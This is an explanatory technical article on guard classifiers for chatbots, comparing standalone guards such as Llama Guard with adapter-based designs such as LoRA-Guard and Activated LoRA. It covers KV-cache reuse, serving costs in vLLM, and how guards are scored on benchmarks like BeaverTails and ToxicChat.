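# Adapter-based guard classifiers for language models

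## Guard classifiers, low-rank adapters and the cost of running a model

A guard classifier is a model, or a component of a model, that labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe, sometimes with a category of harm such as violence or fraud. Companies that offer chatbots run one alongside the host model, the language model that answers the user. Most guards are full language models, so the operator pays to run two models for each conversation. An adapter-based guard is meant to avoid the need for a second model. Developers train a small set of extra weights and attach them to the host, so that the screening relies mostly on the host's existing ability to process language.

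A guard can screen the user's prompt before generation, and if it labels the prompt "unsafe", the system can refuse without calling the host. A guard can also screen the response after generation, usually together with the prompt, and the system can withhold what the host wrote. The two checks can give different labels to the same exchange. For example, if the host politely refuses a harmful question, the prompt is unsafe but the response is safe. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *BeaverTails* for judging question and answer together, because filtering prompts alone rejects many questions that the host could have answered harmlessly.

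Developers already train most public chatbots to refuse harmful requests. The main reason to add a second safeguard is the jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around that training, for instance by using a language that was rare in the training data or by forbidding the model its usual phrases of refusal. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding its guard to a chatbot cut the success rate of jailbreak attacks from 79.8% to 2.4%. That is the developers' own figure, against the attacks of 2024, but the size of the drop explains the interest in guards. A guard also has a practical advantage, mentioned in *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in that the operator can enforce a policy without altering the chatbot itself.

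### The standalone guard

A standalone guard is a separate model with its own weights, the numbers a model learns in training. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) established this approach. The team at Meta fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, meaning they trained it further on examples of the task. They used three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses labelled by Meta's in-house red team, and kept the rest for evaluation.

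Llama Guard's input has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the required output format. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and follows "unsafe" with a line listing the codes of the violated categories. Both words are single tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word), so the probability the model gives the first token can also be used as a score between 0 and 1.

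When the policy is part of the model's input, an operator can change it by editing text. Inan and colleagues taught the model to apply the categories listed in its input, rather than a fixed idea of harm, by removing the category that the conversation violated from some training examples and changing the correct answer to "safe".

Later standalone guards include ShieldGemma from Google, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI, and the Granite Guardian family from IBM (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2025). Granite Guardian was built to work with any language model, so an operator can replace the host model and keep the guard.

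It also duplicates memory use and computation. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter guard takes up about 14 GB of memory on top of what the host needs, which is too much for a phone. Much of that memory holds general language ability that the host already has. LoRA-Guard, an early adapter-based design by Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024), starts from this overlap. The guard also has to process the conversation from the beginning, even though the host has just done so.

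### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

How much that second reading costs depends on how a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, handles text. In each layer the model holds a vector x for every token and multiplies it by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The layer then compares a token's query with the keys of all tokens up to that point, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

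h = softmax(q · K / √d) V

Here q is the current token's query, K and V are the keys and values so far, and d is the length of a key. A token attends only to what came before it, so later tokens cannot change its key or value. The software therefore stores keys and values in what is called the KV cache.

Suppose a user asks, "How do I get red wine out of a wool rug?", which is 12 tokens long. During prefill, the host passes all 12 tokens through its layers in parallel, fills the cache with 12 entries per layer, and produces the first token of the answer. During decoding, the host passes that new token through the layers, computes one new query, key and value in each layer, compares the query with the stored keys, and produces the next token. It repeats this until the answer ends. After an answer of 150 tokens, the cache holds about 160 entries per layer. If the user then adds "The stain is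 already dry", the host needs to prefill only the new sentence.

A standalone guard that checks the answer cannot use any of these entries. Its weight matrices differ from the host's, so its keys and values differ too, and it may also split the text into different tokens. So it must prefill its policy text and the whole conversation before it can output "safe".

Prefill and decoding have different hardware bottlenecks. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual test, which compares a workload's arithmetic operations per byte fetched from memory with the chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. The workload is compute-bound if its ratio is higher than the chip's and memory-bound if it is lower. Prefill is compute-bound because each weight the chip fetches serves every token of the input. Decoding is memory-bound because the chip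 fetches all the weights to process a single token, which leaves its arithmetic units mostly idle.

Servers reduce this problem by decoding for many users at once, so that each fetch of the weights serves all of them. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains that sharing fetches this way does not work for the cache, because every conversation has its own and the chip rereads it at every step. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives a cache size of 500 KB per token for Llama 3.1 at 405 billion parameters, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens would take 50 GB.

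A guard that reads a long conversation and answers with one word does almost all of its work in prefill, so it competes with other work for the processor's arithmetic units. A guard that runs a small calculation at each decoding step may add very little time, because it can use arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle, though a server with large batches has fewer idle units.

### Low-rank adapters

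An adapter is a small set of trained weights that changes what a larger, frozen model does. The commonest kind is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. It replaces a weight matrix W with

W + (α/r)BA

where W stays as it was and training changes only A and B. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, which the developer keeps far below d and k, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the change. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

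If W is a 4096 × 4096 matrix, it has 16,777,216 parameters. At rank 16, A and B together have 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 parameters, or 0.8% as many. Adapting two such matrices in each of 32 layers would mean training about 8.4 million parameters, which take up roughly 17 MB at two bytes each.

After training, the developer can permanently add the product (α/r)BA to W, and the adapted model then runs at exactly the speed of the original. The developer can instead keep the adapter separate and switch it on and off, which lets one frozen model serve many tasks. Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would need about 354 GB of storage this way, compared with 35 TB for 100 full copies. A guard on a live host has to keep its adapter separate, because merging it would turn the host itself into a classifier.

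The adapter's small parameter count saves memory but does not reduce the computation needed to run the model. With the adapter switched on, each token still requires 16.8 million multiplications for W, plus 131,072 for the adapter.

### What a guard can share with its host

A guard and its host can share weights in memory, cached keys and values, and computation, but sharing one of these does not guarantee sharing the others.

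A guard built as a switchable LoRA adapter on the host model shares the host's frozen weights, which removes the need for a second 14 GB copy. The guard still makes its own pass over the conversation.

A guard that shares the host's cache starts from the keys and values the host has already stored, which saves the second prefill. An ordinary LoRA adapter cannot do this because it adds its own contribution to each token's key, W times x, so the host's stored keys are wrong for the guard. Correcting the adapted matrices alone is not enough. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, point out that a change in one attention layer alters the input to every later layer, so the whole text has to go through the whole network again.

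Sharing computation goes further because the guard reuses the internal vectors that the host already produces as it reads or writes each token. The guard adds a small calculation of its own, so it doesn't need a second pass through the large matrices.

A guard described as using LoRA may share all, some or none of these. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA made their Aegis-Guard models by training rank-16 adapters on a frozen Llama Guard, using 11,000 samples. An operator who puts Aegis-Guard in front of a chatbot must still load Llama Guard's 7 billion parameters, keep a second cache and run a second pass. LoRA reduced the resources needed to train the guard, but not those needed to run it. Llama Guard is also poorly suited to being the chatbot itself, because Inan and colleagues gave it no safety training for chat and warn that it may produce unsafe text in that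 role.

For its next guard, NVIDIA applied parameter-efficient tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA, to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025, *Aegis2.0*). An operator whose host is that same model could in principle keep one copy of the weights for both the host and the guard. With any other host, the guard is again a second model.

### Scoring a guard

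Suppose a guard screens 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are unsafe.

| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompt | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe prompt | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard catches, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, 80 of 125, or 0.64. The false positive rate is the share of safe items that the guard flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Accuracy would be 93.5%, only 3.5 percentage points higher than the 90% for a guard that passed everything.

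F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71. It is low if either one is low. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports examples of both cases from older moderation tools run on real chatbot queries. OpenAI's tool had a precision of 84.3% but a recall of only 11.7%, which gave an F1 of 20.6%. HateBERT had a recall of 77.3% but a precision of 6.3%, for an F1 of 11.6%.

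All of these numbers depend on a threshold, the score above which the guard labels an item unsafe. Two other measures cover every threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it, the AUC, equals the chance that a random unsafe item scores higher than a random safe one. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Inan and colleagues preferred AUPRC because it focuses on the unsafe class and helps an operator choose a threshold. Neither area can be computed for a guard that returns only a label.

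A guard can rank items well and still have a badly placed threshold. Ghosh and colleagues trained two versions of Aegis-Guard that differ only in whether they learned to treat samples annotators had marked "Needs Caution" as unsafe or safe. On NVIDIA's own test set, both have an AUPRC of 0.941, but their F1 scores are 0.85 and 0.76.

Six test sets recur in work on guards:

- BeaverTails consists of question-and-answer pairs in 14 harm categories, 30,207 of them in the smaller version, and each pair carries one label for the whole.
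- WildGuard's test set has 1,725 prompt-response pairs, many of them jailbreak attempts, with separate human labels for harm in the prompt, harm in the response, and refusal.
- Aegis 2.0 has 34,248 samples, 1,984 of them for testing, under 12 core and 9 finer categories. Where annotators found a conversation unsafe, a vote of three language models decided whether the response itself was.
- ToxicChat holds 10,166 queries that real users sent to a public demo of the Vicuna chatbot in the spring of 2023.
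- OpenAI Moderation is a set of 1,680 prompts, without responses, from the work of Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) on OpenAI's moderation system.
- *XSTest* (2023) probes for false alarms with safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to blow up a balloon. Rao and colleagues added responses to it.

Scores from different datasets are not comparable, partly because the share of unsafe items differs. It is 57% in the smaller BeaverTails and 7.1% in ToxicChat. With its recall fixed at 0.80 and its false positive rate at 5%, the guard in the table would have a precision of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.87 at BeaverTails' share, but only 0.55 and 0.65 at ToxicChat's. If one prompt in a thousand were unsafe, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. AUPRC also depends on the share of unsafe items (a guard that scored at random would get about 0.57 on BeaverTails and 0.07 on ToxicChat),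 but AUC does not.

The labels are also less reliable than scores reported to three decimals suggest. Rao and colleagues measured how well annotators agreed on whether responses were harmful and found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The Aegis 2.0 annotators agreed about 74% of the time. A gap of a point or two between guards on such data is weak evidence that either is better.

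Each test set also reflects its own policy, and a guard that follows a different policy scores lower as a result. On OpenAI Moderation, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.837 with its own harm categories. Without changing the weights, Inan and colleagues raised this to 0.847 by putting OpenAI's categories in the prompt, and to 0.872 by adding descriptions and a few examples.

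## Switching an adapter on to turn the host into a guard

Elesedy and colleagues at Samsung's research institute in the UK first described this idea in full in 2024, with LoRA-Guard. A single copy of a chat model answers the user with the adapters off, and scores text for harm with the adapters on and a different output layer attached.

### Two paths through one model

A chat model can be written as three functions applied in turn. The embedding φ converts tokens to vectors, the feature map f (the stack of transformer layers) turns those into richer vectors, and the language head h_chat turns the result into a score for every token that could come next. LoRA-Guard keeps φ and swaps the other two:

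chat: h_chat(f(φ(x)))

guard: h_guard(f′(φ(x)))

Here f′ is the same stack of layers with the adapters switched on, and h_guard, the guard head, is a small linear layer that outputs harm scores instead of words. To check an answer about a stained rug, the software switches the adapters on, passes the question and answer through the layers once, and reads the scores from the guard head.

The chat output cannot change, because training leaves the host's weights alone and chat runs exactly the same calculation as before, with the adapters switched off and the guard head unused. Safety fine-tuning does not guarantee this. Elesedy and colleagues contrast their design with Self-Guard, a 2023 method that trains the chat model to review its own responses and tag the harmful ones. Self-Guard also avoids a second model, but it changes the chat model's weights, so the model may lose some of its earlier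 abilities.

The guarantee holds only if the software keeps the host and guard paths separate. If the host reused keys and values that the guard computed, its answers could change.

Metinov and Arziev (2026), in *Glance*, tested this switching on a 9-billion-parameter model with a rank-16 adapter for ordering search results, not for safety. They alternated between ranking and answering 20 times. The model gave the same answer every time the adapter was off and bit-identical ranking scores every time it was on. Switching the adapter off took a median of 11 milliseconds, and switching it back on took 2.8. When they left it on while the model answered questions, the answers averaged 2.5 words instead of 3.1, so an adapter trained for one task can affect the model's output on another if it is left on.

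### Training the adapters and the guard head

Elesedy and colleagues used three Meta chat models as hosts: Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They froze each host and added adapters of rank 32, with α = 64, only to the query and key matrices in every attention layer.

In the smallest host, the query matrix is 2048 × 2048, so its adapter has 32 × (2048 + 2048) = 131,072 parameters. The key matrix is only 512 × 2048, because several queries share each key in this model, so its adapter has 32 × (2048 + 512) = 81,920. The total is 212,992 per layer, or 3.4 million over 16 layers. The guard head adds only about 31,000. At two bytes per parameter, the guard takes up about 7 MB. The same calculation gives 9.2 million parameters for the 3B host and 13.6 million for the 8B host.

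The training data was the smaller version of BeaverTails, split into 24,672 question-and-answer pairs for training, 2,514 for validation and 3,021 for testing. The guard head has 15 outputs, one for safe or unsafe and one for each of the dataset's 14 harm categories. Each output gives its own probability, so a pair can fall into several categories at once. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, has two parts of equal weight:

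ℓ = ½ ℓ_unsafe + ½ ℓ_category

The first part of the loss is the binary cross-entropy of the safe/unsafe output. If the guard gives a pair probability p of being unsafe, this is −log p when the pair is unsafe and −log(1 − p) when it is safe. The second part is the average of the same quantity over the 14 categories, so the safe/unsafe output counts as much as all the categories combined.

Rare categories need a further correction, since a guard could get a low loss on them by never predicting them. Elesedy and colleagues multiplied the positive term in each output's loss by the ratio of negative to positive examples. If a category applied to 2% of the pairs, each of those pairs would count 49 times as much as a pair outside the category.

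The team trained for 30 epochs (passes through the data), though they found that far fewer were enough. They kept the version with the best AUPRC on the validation pairs and repeated everything with three random seeds, which set the adapters' starting values and the training-validation split.

A bigger adapter is not necessarily better. The first published version of LoRA-Guard, which used older hosts and trained on ToxicChat, compared several ranks. With Llama 3 8B as the host and a batch size of 16, the median AUPRC was 0.90 at rank 8, 0.91 at rank 32 and 0.74 at rank 128. Each run had only 4,096 training examples, which may be too few for the 54.5 million parameters of the largest adapter.

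### Results on BeaverTails

The table gives the results on the BeaverTails test pairs at a threshold of 0.5. LoRA-Guard's figures are medians over three seeds, with the gap between the highest and lowest results in brackets. Llama Guard 3 is a later release in Meta's line of standalone guards. The last row shows Llama Guard 2 after full fine-tuning on BeaverTails.

| Guard | Added parameters | AUPRC | F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
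|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard, 1B host | 3.4 million | 0.94 (0.01) | 0.87 (0.01) | 0.85 (0.06) | 0.16 (0.07) |
| LoRA-Guard, 3B host | 9.2 million | 0.95 (0.00) | 0.86 (0.06) | 0.82 (0.15) | 0.11 (0.10) |
| LoRA-Guard, 8B host | 13.6 million | 0.95 (0.01) | 0.88 (0.01) | 0.88 (0.02) | 0.15 (0.06) |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1 billion | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8 billion | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
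| Llama Guard 2 8B, fine-tuned | 8 billion | – | 0.85 | – | 0.10 |

Out of 1,000 pairs with BeaverTails' mix of safe and unsafe content, 570 would be unsafe and 430 safe. At the rates in the table, LoRA-Guard on the 8B host would catch about 502 of the unsafe pairs and wrongly flag about 65 safe ones. Llama Guard 3 8B would catch about 296 and wrongly flag about 13. An operator who mostly worries that false flags will annoy users could reasonably prefer Llama Guard 3 at this threshold, even though LoRA-Guard ranks the pairs better.

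LoRA-Guard had a large advantage here, because its adapters trained on pairs from the same dataset. According to Elesedy and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 did not train on BeaverTails, although they warn that its training data may overlap with the test pairs. They also point out that BeaverTails has a low threshold for calling something unsafe. Llama Guard 3 seems to have a higher one, since it misses about half of what the annotators called unsafe, but the annotators agree with 95% of its flags.

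The fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 is a fairer comparison because it was also trained on BeaverTails. Its F1 of 0.85 is slightly below LoRA-Guard's 0.86 to 0.88, and its false positive rate of 0.10 is slightly better. The two results come from different splits of the data, so differences this small mean little. Still, the comparison supports the idea that training a few million parameters can fit a chat model to this dataset about as well as retraining all 8 billion parameters of a dedicated guard.

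Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) object in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* that published comparisons of LoRA-based guards do not isolate the effect of the adapters, because they also change the base model and the training data. They ran a controlled test on two 400-million-parameter models, an encoder, which reads text in both directions and does not generate any, and a decoder, the type that chat models belong to. Both models labelled prompts from Aegis 2.0 as safe or unsafe. At conventional learning rates (the size of each training step), full fine-tuning of the encoder beat LoRA by 2.1 percentage points of balanced accuracy, the average of the recall on unsafe and on safe prompts. When the team chose both learning rates by the same search, LoRA scored 84.5% and full fine-tuning 84.1%. The decoder showed a gap of 2.8 points at the conventional rates, but the team did not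 run the search on it. So LoRA can match full fine-tuning on this task, at least in a small encoder, but it is sensitive to its settings. At five times the conventional rate, LoRA's accuracy on the encoder's validation data fell to 68.0%, against 83.2% for full fine-tuning.

LoRA-Guard has a related problem when it is trained with different seeds. On the 3B host, AUPRC barely changed between seeds, but recall varied by 0.15 and the false positive rate by 0.10. The three runs ranked the pairs almost equally well, but their scores fell differently around the 0.5 threshold. An operator would need to choose a threshold for each trained copy, using labelled examples from the actual service.

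The size of the host made little difference. Training the guard head without adapters gave an AUPRC of 0.91 to 0.93, which suggests that even the 1B host represents most of the information needed for this test.

The category outputs are less reliable than the safe/unsafe output. Privacy violations, child abuse and violence have AUPRCs between 0.82 and 0.87 on all three hosts. Controversial topics get 0.47 to 0.54, terrorism and organised crime 0.27 to 0.32, and misinformation about ethics, laws and safety only 0.17 to 0.24. Rarity may explain some of the low scores, since AUPRC depends on a category's share of the data. Misinformation is probably also hard to detect because a false claim about a law can be worded exactly like a true one. An operator could still block pairs using the safe/unsafe output, but a rule that treats misinformation differently from other harms would often act on the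 wrong pairs.

### Why the guard has to read the conversation again

LoRA-Guard shares the host's weights, but like any guard built on an ordinary LoRA adapter, it cannot rely on the host's cache. Leaving the value matrices unadapted barely helps, because every layer after the first receives altered input. The 1B host caches one set of keys and one set of values in each of its 16 layers, and the guard could reuse only one of those 32 sets, the first layer's values.

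The guard has to run its own prefill over the whole conversation. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* that this significantly delays an adapter's first token.

The host also cannot continue from the guard's cache if the guard screens a prompt before the host answers. After ranking search results with the adapter on, Metinov and Arziev's main system must therefore reread the selected ones (about 1,500 tokens) with the adapter off before it answers. A guard that checks both the prompt and the response could save its own keys and values from the first check, but the operator would then have to store two caches for each conversation.

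LoRA-Guard advertises a "100-1000x" saving in guard parameters. On the 1B host, 3.4 million added parameters replace a 1-billion-parameter guard, a factor of about 300. On the 8B host, the factor is about 600. The arithmetic per token does not shrink, and on the 8B host it is slightly more than in a standalone 8B guard. A separate 1B guard would need about an eighth as much.

LoRA-Guard does save some computation. Its categories are built into the guard head, so it processes no policy text, and it gets all 15 scores from one prefill without decoding. Elesedy and colleagues report parameter counts but not running times, so their results don't show how much time this saves. The design makes most sense on a phone, where a second model may not fit in memory. On a server with memory to spare, a small standalone guard could take less computation.

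*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) tries to save memory and computation on phones by doing without the guard. It trains a soft prompt, a short sequence of vectors placed before the user's input, to make the host behave more safely. It reports less than 1% extra memory and less than 10% extra computation, whereas a host with a separate guard needs about twice the resources of the host alone. The soft prompt changes the host's answers, which LoRA-Guard's design prevents.

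### Weight access and fixed categories

Elesedy and colleagues name two limits of LoRA-Guard. The operator needs the host's weights, so a company that rents a chatbot through another firm's interface cannot add the guard to it. The categories are also fixed, and adding a fifteenth would take new labelled examples and another round of training, whereas an operator of Llama Guard can edit the policy text. The team says that a guard of this kind could learn to follow changing policies, but did not test this.

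The gaming company Roblox has since trained an adapter this way. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes Roblox Guard 1.0, a rank-16 LoRA adaptation of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its training set has more than 384,000 policy instructions with varying sets of categories, so the model learns to apply whichever policy is in its input. LoRA-Guard's fixed categories therefore come from its output head and training data, not from LoRA itself. Unlike LoRA-Guard, Roblox Guard 1.0 has to read the policy text at every check.

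### Later guards that adapt a frozen model

Most of the guards from 2025 and 2026 that adapt a frozen model with LoRA write their verdict as text instead of using a classification head. They also adapt more of the model. *SEALGuard* (2025), for Southeast Asian languages, puts adapters in the word embeddings, the attention layers and the feed-forward layers (the part of each transformer layer that processes every token separately). *IndicGuard* (2026), for Indic languages, adapts the attention and feed-forward layers of Google's Gemma 3 at rank 16. It reads a list of 23 categories and writes separate verdicts for the user's message and the response, followed by the categories violated.

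As with NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 guard, an operator avoids running a second model only if the host is the model the adapter was trained on.

Writing the verdict as text takes at least one decoding step, and a structured answer with categories takes many. A text verdict alone does not seem to improve accuracy. In the experiment by Alderete and colleagues, replacing the classification head with a one-word verdict changed the LoRA decoder's balanced accuracy by 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Training the decoder to add a one-sentence reason after the verdict raised accuracy by 4.0 points over the verdict alone. A sentence of the same length with no content did not help, so the gain seems to come from the content of the reasons. Because the reason comes after the verdict, the software could stop generation after the first word and keep the improvement.

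*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) puts two adapters on one frozen Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both have rank 16 and cover all the linear layers. If that means the seven large matrices in each layer, each adapter has about 42 million parameters, three times as many as LoRA-Guard's on a host of the same size. The guard adapter reads the prompt followed by 32 trained tokens: 8 for a harmless interpretation of the request, 8 for a harmful one and 16 for weighing the two. It processes them all in a single prefill, then writes its verdict and the phrases that made the prompt unsafe. Islam and colleagues trained it to imitate a guard that writes out the same reasoning in words, and it ran 19.4 times faster than that guard when handling one prompt at a time. Guards that write out their reasoning are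 unusually slow, and this method would save much less time compared with a guard that outputs a single word.

The other adapter writes out the reasoning if someone asks for it. It reuses the keys and values that the guard adapter has already cached, although its weights are different. An ordinary LoRA adapter would not work reliably from such a cache, but Islam and colleagues trained the two together, so the second learned to work from what the first computes. Only the explanation adapter can reuse a cache this way, and the guard adapter still has to read the whole prompt from the beginning.

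## Activating the adapter late so that it can reuse the host's cache

Greenewald and colleagues at IBM Research developed Activated LoRA (aLoRA), which lets a guard classify a conversation without processing it a second time. The adapter stays off during the conversation and turns on only for a short instruction at the end, so the guard can reuse the keys and values that the host has already stored.

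### How Activated LoRA works

An ordinary LoRA adapter adds its correction, Δ = (α/r)BA, to the weight matrices for every token. aLoRA adds it only from a chosen token onward, called the invocation point. For tokens before that point, each attention layer computes

q = W_Q x,  k = W_K x,  v = W_V x

and from the invocation point onward it computes

q = (W_Q + Δ_Q) x,  k = (W_K + Δ_K) x,  v = (W_V + Δ_V) x

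The first line contains no Δ, so it is the same calculation that the host does when it reads or writes those tokens.

Suppose the host has just answered the question about the wool rug, and its cache holds about 160 entries per layer. The software adds an invocation sequence to the end of the conversation. In IBM's adapters, this is usually three or four tokens: chat-format markers around a word that names the task, such as "jailbreak". Only these tokens pass through the model with the adapter on. In each layer, the model compares their queries with the host's stored keys and with the invocation sequence's own keys. The output at the last invocation token gives the first token of the verdict, so a guard that answers with one token is then finished.

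Greenewald and colleagues prove that reusing the cache this way is exact. In the first layer, the conversation's tokens have the same input and the same weights with or without the adapter, so their keys, values and outputs are the same. Those outputs are the second layer's input, so the same holds there and in every later layer. The proof also covers adapters in the feed-forward layers, as long as they switch on at the same point.

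aLoRA also needs less computation than ordinary LoRA to produce its first token. If C tokens are in the cache and N tokens are new, the computation grows with C × N for aLoRA and with (C + N)² for ordinary LoRA. For the rug conversation with a four-token invocation sequence, those are 160 × 4 = 640 and 164² = 26,896, a factor of 42. The formulas leave out constants, so they don't predict running time, but they show why the advantage grows with the length of the conversation. The guard needs less memory too, because aLoRA adds 4 entries per layer to the cache, compared with 164 for ordinary LoRA.

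Developers train an aLoRA adapter much like an ordinary one, except that the adapter stays off before the invocation point, as it does in use, so it learns to work from the host's unmodified states. Each training example contains an input, the invocation sequence and the correct output, and the loss covers only the output.

### Three ways to share the cache

The rug example is the simplest case, where the guard checks a response that the host has finished. The host has already processed nearly everything the guard needs.

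A guard can also check a prompt before the host answers. There is no cache yet for the new prompt, so the guard's request creates one. The model processes the prompt with the adapter off, then switches the adapter on for the invocation sequence and generates the verdict. If the guard classifies the prompt as safe, the host reuses the cache entries for the prompt, ignores those for the invocation sequence and the verdict, and starts generating its answer. The model therefore processes the prompt once, rather than twice as it would with an ordinary LoRA guard such as LoRA-Guard.

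The saving is largest when several guards check the same conversation, for example one for jailbreaks, one for violence and one for factual errors. Five ordinary adapters checking a conversation of 10,000 tokens would each need their own prefill and cache, adding about 50,000 cache entries per layer in total. Five aLoRA adapters with four-token invocation sequences would add about 20, plus a few for their verdicts.

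The host and other adapters can't reuse the keys and values an adapter computes after its invocation point, because these contain the adapter's correction. If the host or another adapter needs a guard's verdict as input, the software has to pass the verdict through the model again as ordinary text. This takes little compute because verdicts are short.

### How the serving software recognises a reusable cache

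The server also has to detect that the guard and the host can use the same cache. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) adds this ability to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models.

vLLM stores the cache in blocks that each cover a fixed number of tokens. It gives every full block a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the tokens in the block, the hash of the block before it, and extra information such as the adapter's ID. When a new request arrives, vLLM calculates the hashes for its text and reuses any stored block with a matching hash. Because each hash depends on the one before, a block matches only if all the earlier text matches as well.

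Including the adapter's ID in each cache block's hash keeps ordinary LoRA adapters from using the wrong cache. aLoRA doesn't need this precaution before the invocation point, so Li and colleagues left the ID out of the hash for those blocks and kept it for later ones. The guard and the host can then reuse each other's blocks from before the invocation point.

The modified vLLM also handles text that is not in the cache, such as a new prompt that the guard sees before the host. In that case, one pass contains both tokens that need the adapter and tokens that don't. vLLM calculates each query, key and value with and without the adapter's correction, then keeps the right version for each token using a mask, which is a list of zeros and ones. The invocation point can differ between requests in the same batch, and ordinary LoRA adapters can run on the same server.

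The guard's input must match the host's from the first token, so the guard has to receive the conversation exactly as the host did, including the operator's instructions to the chatbot. A standalone guard can receive a shortened or reformatted copy, but an aLoRA guard could not reuse the cache if the software changed anything near the start.

### Speed compared with ordinary LoRA

Greenewald and colleagues timed aLoRA on seven models with up to 14 billion parameters. The host processed a prompt and generated an answer of 256 tokens, then either one adapter or five in parallel generated evaluations of 16 tokens each. The adapters had random weights, since the test measured only speed. The setup gave ordinary LoRA a slight advantage because its rank was 8, compared with 32 for aLoRA.

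With prompts of 250 tokens, aLoRA completed the evaluation 2 to 7 times faster than ordinary LoRA. On the longest prompts, it was more than 20 times faster for most models and up to 35 times faster. These figures exclude the time the host took to write its answer. Both methods require that time, so the speedup for the whole exchange was smaller.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test with larger hosts, Granite 3.2 (8 billion parameters), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Mistral Large 2 (123 billion). With prompts of 65,000 tokens, the evaluation was up to 58 times faster overall, and its first token arrived more than 100 times sooner. A guard that answers with a single word would see a gain closer to the first-token figure, since it doesn't need to generate another 15 tokens.

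Much of the hundredfold gain in time to first token comes from shorter queues, since that time includes the wait before the server starts on a request. Prefill alone was at most 45 times faster. Ordinary LoRA requests delayed the ones behind them, in some cases with prompts as short as 512 tokens, while waiting times for aLoRA stayed low. A guard on a lightly loaded server would gain less. Decoding was also up to 21 times faster, which is harder to explain because both kinds of adapter generated the same number of tokens. Li and colleagues suspect that reusing the cache leaves it better arranged in memory.

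The speed-ups were the same when the adapter checked the prompt before the host responded. In that test, the adapter read the prompt and wrote 256 tokens, and the host then used the adapter's cache to write 16 tokens.

The gains depend on the host's cache still being available when the guard runs. Li and colleagues also sent 500 requests at random intervals and varied the arrival rate. aLoRA's advantage grew as the server got busier, but with long prompts it shrank once the cache was full and new conversations began to overwrite old ones. An operator should therefore run the check as soon as the host finishes. A guard that reviews conversations hours later would probably have to prefill them from the beginning.

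All of these speed-ups are relative to ordinary LoRA on the same host, which recomputes the whole conversation. Neither team timed aLoRA against a small standalone guard, which would be much harder to beat. For a conversation of 1,280 tokens and a host with 8 billion parameters, an ordinary LoRA guard passes the whole conversation through the host, and a standalone guard with 1 billion parameters needs about an eighth of that arithmetic. An aLoRA guard passes only 4 tokens through the host, which takes about as much arithmetic as passing 32 tokens through the standalone guard, or a fortieth of what the standalone guard needs for the whole conversation. The speed-up would be much less than fortyfold, because even for 4 tokens the chip has to fetch about 16 GB of host weights, compared with 2 GB for the standalone guard, so the standalone guard could finish first on short conversations.

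Guards can also be much smaller than 1 billion parameters. IBM recommends the main standalone Granite Guardian models for uses that can tolerate moderate cost and delay, such as monitoring and spot checks. For guardrails with stricter limits, its documentation lists smaller models, such as a 38-million-parameter detector of hate, abuse and profanity. By the same arithmetic, that detector could read about 840 tokens with the compute the 8B host uses to process 4, though it covers far fewer harms.

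### Why late activation can need a higher rank

Late activation limits what the adapter can change. An ordinary LoRA guard modifies the keys and values of the conversation itself. When it processes a threat in the middle of a long message, it can mark that passage so that its later queries find it easily. An aLoRA guard has to use the keys and values that the host computed to answer the user, and can only learn better queries for finding the relevant information among them.

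Greenewald and colleagues suggest this is probably why aLoRA sometimes needs a higher rank than ordinary LoRA to perform well, but they present it as an intuition and did not test it directly. None of their experiments needed a rank above 32. Even at that rank, the adapter for a 4096 × 4096 matrix has 1.6% as many parameters as the matrix.

The same limit explains why the adapter turns on at the invocation sequence instead of at the first word of the verdict. During these extra tokens, the adapted weights can collect information from the conversation and store it in their own keys and values, which the model can then use to produce the verdict.

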